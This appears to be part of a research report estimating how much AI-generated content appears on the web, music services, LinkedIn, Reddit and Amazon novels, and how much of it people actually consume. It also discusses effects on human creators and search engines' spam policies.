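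Graphite found that AI generated 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, about twice the audit's figures for those two systems. But Graphite counted only articles, while Allaham and Diakopoulos counted every kind of page, and their most-cited sources included Wikipedia, government sites and scientific journals. So the difference between the two studies doesn't show that either chatbot improved or got worse.

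The AI-generated sources came almost entirely from less familiar sites. The 25 most-cited domains supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. The chatbots also cited thousands of other domains, which they rarely cited again. Some of the AI-generated pages were on respectable sites, including the US government's archive of medical papers, so they were not necessarily slop. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no notice of AI use on any of them.

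A chatbot's citation of a page suggests that the page may have contributed to the answer, but doesn't show whether anyone opened it. The user reads the chatbot's text, which is AI-made whatever its sources are. The citation figures are therefore better evidence of what goes into chatbot answers than of what people read on the web.

### Writing pages for chatbots to quote

Some companies now write pages mainly to get chatbots to quote them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). It resembles search engine optimisation, in which a site owner tries to reach the top of a list of links. With GEO, the owner wants the chatbot to repeat a claim or recommend a product, and the user may never visit the page.

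A common method is for a brand to publish a list of the best products of some kind and put its own first. Suppose a desk company generates 200 such lists, for tall people, small flats, shared offices and so on. Hardly anyone may read them, but if someone asks a chatbot for the best desk for a tall person, the company's list could be one of the few pages that closely match the question. Chatbots readily cite obscure sites, so the company doesn't have to build an audience or a reputation first.

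Researchers have tested which changes to a page make a chatbot more likely to use it, but *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) reports that these tests used simulated or experimental systems and did not measure human visits to a live site. It is therefore uncertain how well GEO works in practice. If it does work, visits to a page become a poor guide to its influence. The desk company's lists, for example, would add almost nothing to the consumption share even if thousands of people acted on their advice.

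### Newspapers and Google Discover

In an audit, Jenna Russell and colleagues found AI use in about 9% of American newspaper articles. They counted each article once, regardless of how many people read it. In the audit's title, they describe such use as "rarely disclosed".

Readers probably encounter less AI text than the 9% suggests, because most of the AI use was in small local papers, while the largest papers have most of the readers. Suppose large papers publish a third of all articles and use AI in 3% of them, while small papers use it in 12% of theirs. Then 9% of all articles involve AI, but if large papers get 80% of the reading, those articles make up only 4.8% of what people read. Some of them will also have been written by reporters who used AI to tidy their sentences. But large publishers are not always cautious. Allaham and Diakopoulos found AI-generated pages from the *Times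 of India* and the *Economic Times* among the chatbots' sources.

Graphite's 14% figure is for Google Search and does not cover Google Discover, which can send readers to very different publications, including the French-language AI sites built to exploit it. The AI-made share of Discover's recommendations could be much higher.

Brown Brothers Media shows how much one feed can affect what people read. If the company published 5,000 articles a month and they received all of the 50 million page views it claimed, they averaged 10,000 views each. Its articles would barely appear in a random sample of web pages, but they would make up a much larger share of what people read. The company's disappearance from Google News suggests that this traffic can also vanish quickly, so a share of reading measured one month may be out of date the next.

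### A range for the consumption share

These findings allow a rough estimate for mid-2026. It covers visits to English web pages with at least a paragraph of text and leaves out apps, social media feeds and chatbot answers. The share of visits to each kind of page is an assumption, because no source measures it.

| Where the visit goes | Assumed share of visits | AI-made, low estimate | AI-made, high estimate |
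|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known sites | 60% | 3% | 12% |
| Smaller sites, mostly found through search | 30% | 8% | 25% |
| Pages that people reach from Discover, ads and similar feeds | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| All visits | 100% | 5% | 20% |

For well-known sites, the high estimate is close to the share that Visokay and colleagues found on the most linked-to domains. The low estimate assumes that these sites use AI much less than the average newspaper in the audit. For smaller sites, 8% is roughly the share of all Bing results that led to machine-written sites. The 25% is the 14% found among classified sites, adjusted upward on the assumption that DeGenTWeb missed nearly half of the machine-written ones. The figures for feeds are guesses.

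Multiplying each group's AI-made share by its share of visits and adding the results gives a low total of 5.2% (1.8 + 2.4 + 1.0) and a high total of 19.7% (7.2 + 7.5 + 5.0). If feeds supplied 20% of visits and well-known sites 50%, the range would be 6% to 24%. If well-known sites had 80%, smaller sites 15% and feeds 5%, it would be 4% to 16%. In all three cases, AI-made pages' share of visits is below 32.8%, the share of English pages that contain AI text.

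Slop must make up an even smaller share of reading, because the estimate includes carefully edited articles that a model helped to write. The estimate also counts a three-second visit the same as a ten-minute one, so if people leave poor pages quickly, AI's share of reading time is smaller than its share of visits.

Counting AI-written answers would raise the total. In Pew's March 2025 records, 58% of the adults made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, and 13% visited a chatbot or similar tool. If such answers made up a tenth of what people read, and web pages the rest, the range of 5% to 20% would become 15% to 28%. Whether these answers count as slop depends on the definition, since chatbot users ask for them but Google shows its summaries without being asked.

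## How much of what people watch, hear and scroll through is AI-made

Music services now receive nearly as many AI-generated tracks as human-made ones, but AI's share of plays is somewhere between 0.3% and 3%. On LinkedIn, posts that AI helped to write get slightly more reactions than other posts. The evidence on video is much weaker.

### Uploads and plays on Deezer

Deezer, a French streaming service, runs its own AI detector on the music it receives, so it can use the same test for uploads and plays. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement from October, reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of deliveries on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams.

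| Date | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks a day (calculated) | AI share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | 1–3% |
| April 2026 | – | 44% | – | Under 3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – | 1–3% |

The April 2025 figures come from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. The next three rows come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026).

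Deliveries of other music to Deezer stayed at about 90,000 to 100,000 tracks a day while AI deliveries tripled. There, at least, AI music has added to what people record rather than replacing it. This counts against the view that AI mostly replaces junk that people used to make by hand.

In January 2026, AI-made tracks made up 39% of uploads but only 1% to 3% of streams. Their share of uploads was therefore 13 to 39 times their share of streams, a rough measure of how far listening lags behind supply.

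Many of the streams were also fake. Deezer judged that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, against 8% of plays across its catalogue. Of every 1,000 plays, 10 to 30 are of AI tracks. At the 85% rate, removing fraudulent plays leaves about 920, of which only 1.5 to 4.5 are of AI tracks. AI's share of genuine listening is then 0.16% to 0.49%, and the ratio rises to between 80 and 240. The true ratio may be lower, because 85% is Deezer's upper figure.

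Fraud also makes the trend hard to read. AI's share of streams seems to have at least doubled between November 2025 and January 2026, but bots could account for the whole increase. Deezer estimated in November that up to 70% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent. Removing that 70% leaves genuine plays of AI tracks at 0.15% of all streams. Removing 85% from the low end of the January range leaves the same share.

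Deezer has reason to publicise these numbers because it sells its detection software to other companies. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which must reduce how often people play them, so figures from services with different policies are a useful check.

### Apple Music and Spotify

Apple uses its own detection software and finds a similar gap. Oliver Schusser, a vice president at Apple Music, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but got less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. AppleMagazine, citing Billboard, reports that 65% of the AI-generated songs on Apple Music have never been played.

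Fake plays may distort Apple's figure less than Deezer's. Apple says manipulation affects under 0.5% of its streams, 9to5Mac reports, compared with 8% at Deezer. But the gap could also mean that Apple catches less of the fraud.

The most detailed evidence concerns Spotify, the largest music streaming service. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) started with a list of 256 million Spotify tracks from Anna's Archive, an unofficial online library. Rather than download the songs, the researchers looked up each track released since January 2024 on Deezer, which labels albums that contain AI music. They found a match for 77% of the tracks. Most of the rest came from countries where Deezer isn't available, such as India and Russia. Although the study covers Spotify, it relies on Deezer's detector.

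| What the researchers counted on Spotify | AI share |
|---|---|
| New releases in one week of November 2025 | Over 40% |
| The whole catalogue | 5.1% |
| Tracks in Spotify's main network of recommendations | 1.2% |
| Royalties from January to May 2026, estimated from plays | About 0.3% |

AI's share of new music releases is about 130 times its share of royalties. Part of that gap comes from the age of the songs people play, not their opinion of AI music, because people play songs from every decade and fully AI-generated songs were rare before 2024. AI's share of the whole catalogue is about an eighth of its share of new releases, so comparing royalties with the catalogue removes most of the effect of age and leaves a gap of about 17 to one.

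Spotify has no plans to exclude AI music from its recommendations, so Deezer's exclusion of it can't be the main reason AI tracks get so few plays. But Spotify's system seldom recommends them either. It learns partly from what people play, so low listening and few recommendations probably reinforce each other.

Most human-made tracks go almost unheard too. In the first five months of 2026, 67.5% of them got fewer than 1,000 plays, which Wu and colleagues call negligible, compared with 92.7% of AI tracks. Human-made tracks were ten times as likely as AI tracks to get at least 100,000 plays and 100 times as likely to get at least 10 million.

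AI music does better among modestly successful tracks. The researchers called a track a "hit" if it had at least 6,000 plays a month, enough to earn about $200 a year. Of the AI tracks released in the latest month they studied, 8,475 were hits. Human musicians averaged about 72,000 hits a month in late 2025. If the two counts are comparable, AI made about one in ten new hits, compared with its 0.3% share of royalties.

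### How much of the AI music is slop

To separate content mills from people who spend weeks on an album with an AI tool, Wu and colleagues classed an AI artist as a producer of slop if the artist released at least 30 tracks a month. Only 2.7% of AI artists released that many, but by October 2025 they were releasing more than half of all new AI tracks. One artist had uploaded over 60,000 tracks. The most varied 1% of AI artists each released music in more than 12 genres, which the researchers took as a sign that they were trying many styles in the hope of a hit.

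The high-volume artists produced 1,772 of the 8,475 hits, or 21%. Slop therefore seems to make up a smaller part of successful AI music than of AI music in general. Its share of plays can't be determined from a count of hits, though, because a few high-volume artists had millions of plays, some of which the researchers suspect came from bots. Their threshold is also based on how often artists release music rather than on quality, so a careless artist who releases five tracks a month doesn't count as a producer of slop.

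### Why most libraries can contain AI music

In October 2026, more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services and brought their saved music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of them had at least one fully AI-generated track. In an eight-country survey included in the same announcement, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. If the newcomers were typical of those users, at least 31% of them were wrong.

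The 57% figure is compatible with AI's tiny share of plays because many people can encounter AI music occasionally even though it makes up very little of what anyone hears. If every library held 500 songs and one saved song in 600 (0.17%) were AI-made, about 57% of libraries would contain at least one. That rate is close to the low estimate of AI's share of genuine listening on Deezer.

Some listeners probably hear much more AI music than others. On Spotify, 84% of human-made tracks led to no recommendations of AI tracks, but nearly 40% of the recommendations that followed an AI track were for other AI tracks. A person who plays one AI song and lets Spotify choose what comes next may hear several more.

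### Songs that are only partly AI-made

Deezer's figures all cover entirely AI-generated tracks. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026).

SubmitHub, a site that musicians use to send songs to playlists and blogs, ran its AI detector on more than a million tracks released in July 2026. MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* reports that the detector classified 23.2% as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing AI audio that people had modified.

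SubmitHub's figure for fully AI-generated music is about half of Deezer's. Deezer's highest figures are for peak days, which explains some of the difference, and SubmitHub's detector may also miss many AI-generated songs. Wu and colleagues submitted eight AI-generated songs to each of 11 distributors, the companies that deliver music to streaming services. Of the two that worked with SubmitHub on detection, Amuse identified four of the songs as AI-made and Ditto identified none. SubmitHub has since introduced new software, but if it still misses half, about 46% of July's releases were fully AI-generated.

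The low consumption shares for music apply only to songs made entirely by AI. None of these sources measures how often people play songs that are partly AI-made. One famous singer who uses a generated backing vocal could bring AI audio to more people than a million AI-made tracks that almost nobody plays.

### Why video is harder to measure

AI could account for a larger share of video views than of video uploads, unlike in music. The ginger cat cartoon alone had about 190 million views, as many as 1.9 million videos with 100 views each.

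One way to study a feed is to open a new account and count the AI clips it receives, as the video-editing company Kapwing did on YouTube. This measures what the platform shows a new user. A new account has no subscriptions or viewing history, so the platform probably recommends what is popular with other people. Someone who has watched cookery lessons and football highlights for ten years will get a very different feed.

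Suppose AI clips make up 20% of what a platform shows to new accounts and 4% of what it shows to everyone else, and new accounts do 5% of all viewing. AI clips then make up 4.8% of all viewing, less than a quarter of the 20% seen on a new test account. A test account could also understate AI's share, because a person who often watches AI cartoons may get a feed full of them.

A count of clips also doesn't measure how long people watch them. If viewers swipe past AI clips after 5 seconds on average but watch other clips for 20, AI clips take up only about 6% of viewing time in a feed where they are 20% of the clips. The researcher must decide by eye which clips are AI-made and which of those are slop. AI-made clips get harder to identify as video models improve, and the copy-editors who judged news articles for Shaib and colleagues could not agree on which ones were slop.

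Estimates of what slop channels earn are even less certain. At the rates assumed earlier, a billion views could be worth $2 million from an American audience or $200,000 from an Indian one.

### AI writing on LinkedIn

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated, probably Pangram Labs' figure of 41%. The study itself examined how readers respond.

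The researchers ran Pangram's open model on 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. The model scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI was involved in writing or editing it. They compared posts by the same author so that people with many followers would not distort the result. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's others received 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that rate holds across the scale, a fully AI-written post gets about 16% more than one written without AI.

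Readers seem to have responded to the length and other features of AI-assisted posts rather than to AI writing as such. These posts were longer, and a post twice as long as an author's others received 24% more engagement. They were also less likely to contain links, and posts with links received 17% less engagement. Length, links and eight other features accounted for 92% of the association between AI assistance and engagement. An author who wrote an equally long post without AI or links would probably get about as much engagement.

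The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose AI use clearly rose received 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting history than in the first, and posted 10.7% more often. Together these changes would give them about 17% more engagement. Authors whose AI use fell received 6.4% less engagement per post but posted 4.5% more often, so using more AI cannot be the only reason people post more. Because authors chose when to use AI, something else, such as a new job or a marketing campaign, could have changed both their writing and their audience.

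If 41% of long posts are AI-generated and each gets 16% more engagement than other long posts, they receive about 45% of all engagement with long posts. This figure is rough because the people who use the most AI might have fewer followers, and reactions are not the same as views. The typical post in the study had 66 reactions, which suggests that the sample contained more successful posts than an ordinary user's feed does. Still, the study found nothing like the huge gap between uploads and plays in music.

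### Lower shares on Reddit

Reddit appears to have much less AI text, but the best study of it is older. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined comments from 2022 to 2024 in 51 Reddit communities and found little AI text overall. The highest monthly share in any community was 8.5%, in a forum for teenagers in February 2023. A science question forum peaked at 6.3% that July, and the main politics forum never exceeded 1.3%. Forums on suicide and mental health had very little.

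The researchers set Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, to flag only texts it rated at least 99% likely to be AI-made. They also left out comments shorter than 250 tokens, about three-quarters of the total. A test this strict must have missed many AI comments.

The AI share peaked in 2023 in all five types of community, although AI use grew afterwards. People may have experimented with ChatGPT when it was new and then stopped, or the detector may have missed text from later models, as Binoculars did on websites. Among long posts in Pangram's more recent sample, Substack had the lowest AI share, at about 10%, which suggests that Reddit's share is now higher than the older study found.

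Part of the difference between LinkedIn and Reddit is probably real. LinkedIn users often write to promote themselves or their companies, while people in a debating forum usually want to express their own opinions. But the studies differ so much in date, detector and length of text that they can't show how large the difference is.

La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of AI and human comments within the same community and month. On both sites, AI comments generally scored about as well as human ones, and in a few cases they scored higher.

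### Where the gap between supply and attention is widest

| Medium | AI share of new material | AI share of attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Over 40% | About 0.3% of royalties | About 130 |
| Apple Music | Over a third | Under 0.5% of plays | Over 66 |
| Deezer | 39% | 1–3% of streams | 13–39 |
| English web pages | A third to a half | 5–20% of visits (rough estimate) | About 2–10 |
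| Long LinkedIn posts | 41% | About 45% of engagement (rough estimate) | About 0.9 |

The gap is therefore not universal, and it varies partly because of the age of what people consume. A new song competes with everything ever recorded, whereas a LinkedIn post competes mainly with other posts from the same few days.

The makers also differ in whether they already have an audience. On Spotify, about 266,000 AI musicians had released only AI tracks, while 105,000 had also released human-made ones. Most therefore started without an audience, and they found it hard to keep one. After a first big hit, the typical daily plays for a human musician's later tracks were 16 times those for earlier ones, compared with only five times for AI musicians. By contrast, a manager who starts using a chatbot to write LinkedIn posts already has colleagues and customers who will see them.

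Short-video feeds, like LinkedIn's, mostly show recent material. But many makers of AI videos, like most AI musicians, start with new accounts and no followers. Video could therefore fall almost anywhere in the table, depending on how readily feeds promote clips from accounts viewers don't follow.

### What platforms would have to publish

A platform could measure the AI-made share of both uploads and views without revealing anyone's viewing history. It would draw one random sample of uploads and another of views from the same month, run the same detector on both, and publish the results with the detector's error rates. Because the second sample is drawn from views, a clip with a million views would be a million times as likely to appear in it as a clip with one. If 4% of views were of AI clips, a sample of 10,000 views would normally give an estimate within 0.4 percentage points of that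 figure, not counting detector errors.

Weedon and colleagues describe a distinction by the investigative publication The Indicator between expressive slop, whose makers typically label it as AI-made, and deceptive slop, whose makers do not. Counting labeled videos would therefore miss much of the deceptive slop, which is more likely to mislead people.

The platform would also have to remove fake views and report how long people watched. Outside researchers should draw the samples, because platforms may prefer a low estimate and companies that sell detectors may prefer a high one.

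The results should also show how AI viewing varies between users. An average of 4% could mean AI makes up 4% of what each person watches, or 80% of what one person in 20 watches and none of what the rest watch.

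## Whether slop misleads readers and displaces better work

Some AI-made false stories have reached millions of people, but no study appears to show that the web as a whole has become less accurate as AI text has spread. Web pages have become somewhat more alike in meaning and more cheerful in tone. The clearest sign of lost income comes from self-published novels on Amazon, where new books with no AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in most genres.

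### Six common beliefs about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues estimated that AI had written or helped write 35% of new pages by mid-2025. They used their monthly samples to test six common beliefs about AI text. For each belief, they measured one feature of the pages and checked whether it rose or fell with the month's share of AI text. They also surveyed about 300 US adults on whether they agreed with each belief.

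| Belief | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are becoming less varied | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 60.9% |
| Falsehoods are becoming more common | Share of factual claims that checkers found false | −0.19 | 75.1% |
| Writing is becoming more cheerful | Share of pages that software classed as positive | 0.56 | 72.0% |
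| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 69.9% |
| Pages are longer but say less | How far software could compress the text | −0.02 | 60.7% |
| Writing styles are becoming uniform | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 83.0% |

Only the correlations for variety of ideas and cheerfulness were statistically significant, and chance could easily have produced the other four. But with 33 months of data, a correlation had to exceed about 0.34 to reach significance, so the study could have missed weaker relationships. The 75.1% may be a misprint, because the paper's figures for that question add up to 110%.

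The loss of variety is small. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical meaning, pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of other pages 0.053. The AI figure is a third higher, but both are so low that two random pages from either group have little in common. The change in tone is larger. AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. If 35% of pages moved from the lower score to the higher one, the web's average would rise from 0.34 to 0.47.

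AI may not have caused all of this difference. Small businesses trying to attract customers use a lot of AI text, and their pages tend to be cheerful and similar even when people write them. Comparing AI and human pages from the same trade would show how much of the cheerfulness comes from the model.

The test of style is also weak. Three-character sequences mostly reflect spelling and common words, so two writers with very different voices can score as similar. The result does little to contradict the 83% who think individual styles are disappearing.

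### Why the accuracy test could miss content mills

To test accuracy, the researchers had a language model pick out up to five factual claims from each page. Fifty people then each looked for evidence on the claims from five pages. The sample was therefore at most 250 pages over 33 months, or seven or eight pages and fewer than 40 claims a month. Even in mid-2025, only two or three of each month's pages would have contained AI text.

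Suppose content mills supply 5% of new pages and get 20% of their claims wrong, while everyone else gets 5% wrong. The overall error rate is then 5.75% instead of 5%, a difference of less than a third of one false claim in a sample of 38. The test would probably also miss a doubled error rate across all AI pages, at 35% of the total, because that would raise the overall rate only to 6.75%.

The sampling rules further reduced the weight of mills. The researchers sampled at most one page per website each month, so a recipe site with 26,000 generated posts counted no more than a site with ten pages. They also counted AI-assisted text, so someone who used a chatbot to tidy their grammar would be in the same group as a mill.

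The error rate included only claims that evidence contradicted. If an article invents an interview, a checker may find nothing about it either way and choose "not enough evidence", so the invention doesn't count as an error. Mills could therefore be very inaccurate even if the study's result is correct.

### False stories and how far they travel

In 2023, NewsGuard said that most of the AI-written sites it had found were not spreading misinformation. But one of them, CelebritiesDeaths.com, reported that April that Joe Biden had died, according to *Ai spam content farm misinformation reports newsguard*, a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The Decoder's *Newsguard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* says that such sites kept repeating false claims about politicians and celebrity deaths, and presenting old events as new.

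No one knows how often content mills get things wrong. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* describes their output as "often inaccurate", but NewsGuard doesn't list sites based on their errors, so the length of its list doesn't measure accuracy. Researchers could compare error rates by checking 1,000 claims from listed sites and 1,000 from human-written sites on the same subjects.

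Reach is easier to measure for videos, because platforms display view counts. The video of a fake coup in France had more than 12 million views on Facebook, and the one about an invented Philippine school grant had more than 1.5 million. Websites rarely publish such figures, so there is no comparable number for the Biden story or the false report about Coca-Cola and the Super Bowl.

People can view a video without believing it. If 1% of the coup video's views came from people who believed it, it misled about 120,000 people, and if 20% did, it misled 2.4 million. The story about the Tasmanian hot spring reached far fewer people, but there is stronger evidence that it did harm because 24 drivers changed their route.

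### How cheap content can squeeze out better work

Slop can harm other makers without deceiving anyone. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use an economic model to show how this could happen. They assume that people's costs rise steeply with quality, while AI costs about a twentieth as much but can't exceed 65% of human quality. Buyers in the model differ in how much they will pay for quality, and more AI content makes it harder for all of them to find what they want.

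A simplified example shows why the middle of the market empties. Suppose a picture's quality runs from 1 to 100, and an illustrator's cost in dollars is the square of the quality, divided by 100. AI pictures have a quality of 65 and sell for $2. A demanding client values each point of quality at $3, so an AI picture is worth $195 to him and leaves him $193 better off. An illustrator has to leave him at least as well off, which limits her price.

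| Quality of the illustrator's picture | Her cost | The most this client would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $49 | $17 |
| 80 | $64 | $47 |
| 90 | $81 | $77 |
| 95 | $90 | $92 |
| 100 | $100 | $107 |

Before AI, the client would have paid up to $210 for the illustrator's picture, which has a quality of 70. Now she can't recover her $49 cost, even though her picture is better than the AI one. Only illustrators whose pictures have a quality above about 93 can still sell to this client at a profit. Clients who care less about quality buy the AI picture.

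The result depends heavily on the ceiling set for the quality of AI pictures. If they reached a quality of 80, the client would pay at most $62 for the best human picture, which costs $100 to make. Zhang and Zhang based their ceiling on the AI systems of late 2025, and systems have improved since.

The model then adds the cost of searching:

buyer's gain = value per point × quality − price − β ln(1 + ηD)

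Here D is the amount of AI content, η sets its scale, and β is how much the clutter burdens a buyer. Once D is large, each doubling adds about the same burden. Buyers face it whether they choose AI or human work, so some who want an excellent human picture stop looking, which can hurt even the best makers.

In Zhang and Zhang's main calculation, buyers gain far more than makers lose. The share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4% to 48.2%, because AI serves people who couldn't afford human work. Consumers' total benefit more than quadruples. Human makers sell to 12.8% of consumers instead of 14.4%, and their price falls from 2.32 to 2.00, so their revenue drops by 23%. (The paper puts the fall in the average price at 72.3%, but its own prices and market shares imply about 42%.)

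Society as a whole loses only if β is high, in which case total welfare rises with the first AI content and falls as more arrives. Nobody has measured β. Zhang and Zhang set it at 2.0 in their simulation because that value produces the rise and fall. Only 18% of the original human makers are still in business at the end of the simulation, but this is not a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings in which some makers survive and others don't.

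*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presents an earlier model that is more pessimistic because it defines low-quality content as harmful and assumes that AI lowers the cost of producing it more than the cost of producing good work. In that model, cheaper AI always makes society worse off, and a platform may profit from promoting low-quality content.

A third model, by the marketing researchers Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu, also suggests that search matters. According to the University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators* (2026), they found that mediocre AI content clogs recommendation systems and harms both consumers and professional creators. Better AI content can help both groups, partly because professionals can use the tools themselves. Zou said the problem would not exist if consumers could clearly identify professionals'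 work and go straight to it.

### Novels on Amazon

The most detailed evidence on lost income concerns self-published genre fiction, such as romances and thrillers. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran Pangram's detector on the full text of 14,419 novels released from January 2023 to March 2026, and matched them with daily Amazon sales. The detector flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20% of the novels. These novels brought in 11.3% of revenue, about half as much per book as novels with no AI text, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

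AI novels that sell poorly would lower the average revenue per book even if they took no sales from other books. The researchers therefore compared revenue separately for novels with no AI text, counting up to 90 days after release. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre where AI text had arrived last and was least common. This fits the idea that AI novels were taking sales from novels without AI text in the other genres.

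But authors chose whether to use AI. If some of the better-selling ones started using it, their new books would no longer count in the group without AI text, and that group's average would fall even if no author had lost sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their evidence as associational. A stronger test would track sales from book to book for authors who never used AI.

The number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. This is the study's most striking figure, but it is less informative because revenue per book could have fallen on this measure without AI. The sample leaves out everything released before 2023, so the number on sale had to grow from a very low start, and novels usually sell less as they age.

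Some producers resemble content mills. One romance author reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 per novel. But the highest-earning novel with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies.

Readers may have gained slightly from the increase in e-books. Monthly releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of research by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel. Average quality, which they measured mainly by the number of reader ratings, fell. This decline alone would have reduced the benefit to readers by 13%, but the extra books included more that readers liked, so the benefit rose by about 5% overall.

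Established authors don't seem to have stopped writing either. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), the latest version of the research, reports that authors who were already active have released more books overall, while their output without AI has stayed stable. They may be earning less per book.

### 3D models and pictures

CGTrader is a marketplace where designers sell digital objects for games, films and 3D printing. It began accepting AI-generated models about a year before it published its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026). In the year to May 2026, these models made up 17.6% of uploads but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. Those figures imply that AI-generated models sold, on average, for about 42% of the price of other models.

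As with songs, older work accounts for part of the gap between uploads and purchases. AI's share of purchases also grew from about 1% to 3.5% over the year. But quality is an obstacle. In CGTrader's survey, 20% of buyers had tried AI models and found them not good enough, while 5% said they worked well.

Designers faced a harder market. The number of models for sale rose by 18.5%, units sold rose by only 5.1%, and the average price fell by 9.7%. If that average reflects what buyers paid, total revenue fell by about 5%. The pressure on prices came mainly from other designers rather than AI, because more than 80% of the uploads were not AI-generated and AI-generated models accounted for only about one dollar in 90 of revenue. This may not hold if many designers uploaded AI work without declaring it.

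A marketplace for pictures had very different results after it admitted AI-generated images. The number of images for sale soared, the number of human-made ones fell sharply, and buyers preferred the AI images, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025). Buyers also got more variety and better quality. A customer can judge a picture at a glance, but a 3D model has to work in other software, and a 3D print can fail if the model's surface has a hole in it.

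AI can also reduce what people make for an audience rather than for sale. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art, before and after the launch of a popular image generator. Illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool posted significantly less, and illustrations received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs a consistent style across panels. This fits Zhang and Zhang's idea of a ceiling, since AI displaced the work it could match.

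### Visitors lost to mills and visitors lost to AI answers

No published study appears to have measured how many readers news sites and blogs lose to content mills. Brown Brothers Media's articles took some of the top places in Google News, so the loss to particular publishers could be large. But publishers can also lose visitors when a search engine answers a reader's question directly, which would happen even without mills.

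Suppose 1,000 people search for a subject that a newspaper covers:

| | Visits to any website | Visits to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 300 |
| A mill's page takes a higher place | 600 | 240 |
| An AI answer appears above the results | 480 | 240 |

The newspaper loses 60 visits in both cases, and its own records look the same. Removing the mill would bring the readers back in the first case but not in the second. A publisher whose traffic has fallen since 2022 therefore can't blame mills without knowing where its former readers went.

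### What people say and what they choose

Many people say they dislike AI content. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Pew polls in which half of Americans said they liked a painting less after learning that AI had made it, and 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38% in 2022. EMARKETER's *AI slop makes authentic brand content a more valuable attention driver* reports that 27% of people want to spend less time online because of low-quality AI posts. People's general opinions of AI seem to influence these answers. Among people who took a side in Dolezal and colleagues' survey, those with an unfavourable view of AI agreed with the six beliefs 91.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for everyone else.

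People's choices are more mixed than their survey answers. CGTrader's customers mostly avoided AI models, but buyers in the picture marketplace preferred AI images, and LinkedIn users reacted slightly more to posts written with AI's help. Survey respondents give their views on AI in general, whereas buyers judge one item at one price. Engagement can also come from people who dislike the content, since an angry comment on a fake news video counts as much as a friendly one.

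Buyers may also not know whether a novel contains AI text. None of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed this, and the researchers could not tell how much the lack of disclosure helped sales. Amazon could find out by showing an AI label to a random half of its shoppers and comparing how many in each group bought the same book.

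## Whether search engines, advertisers and platforms can contain slop

Search engines and platforms can take away most of a particular mill's audience, but they have not stopped slop from growing. DoubleVerify's count of monthly ad requests on slop pages more than quadrupled between January and September 2026. Google released three updates against search spam in those months and began a fourth. The count might have risen faster without the updates, and mills also get visitors from ads and social feeds.

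### Ranking

In March 2024, Google replaced its rule against automatically generated text with a ban on "scaled content abuse", explaining that it was no longer always clear whether low-quality pages came purely from automation. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this abuse as producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users, "no matter how it's created". A site with 1,000 near-identical lists breaks the rule whether freelancers or a language model wrote them, but a plumber's site with one accurate AI-written page does not.

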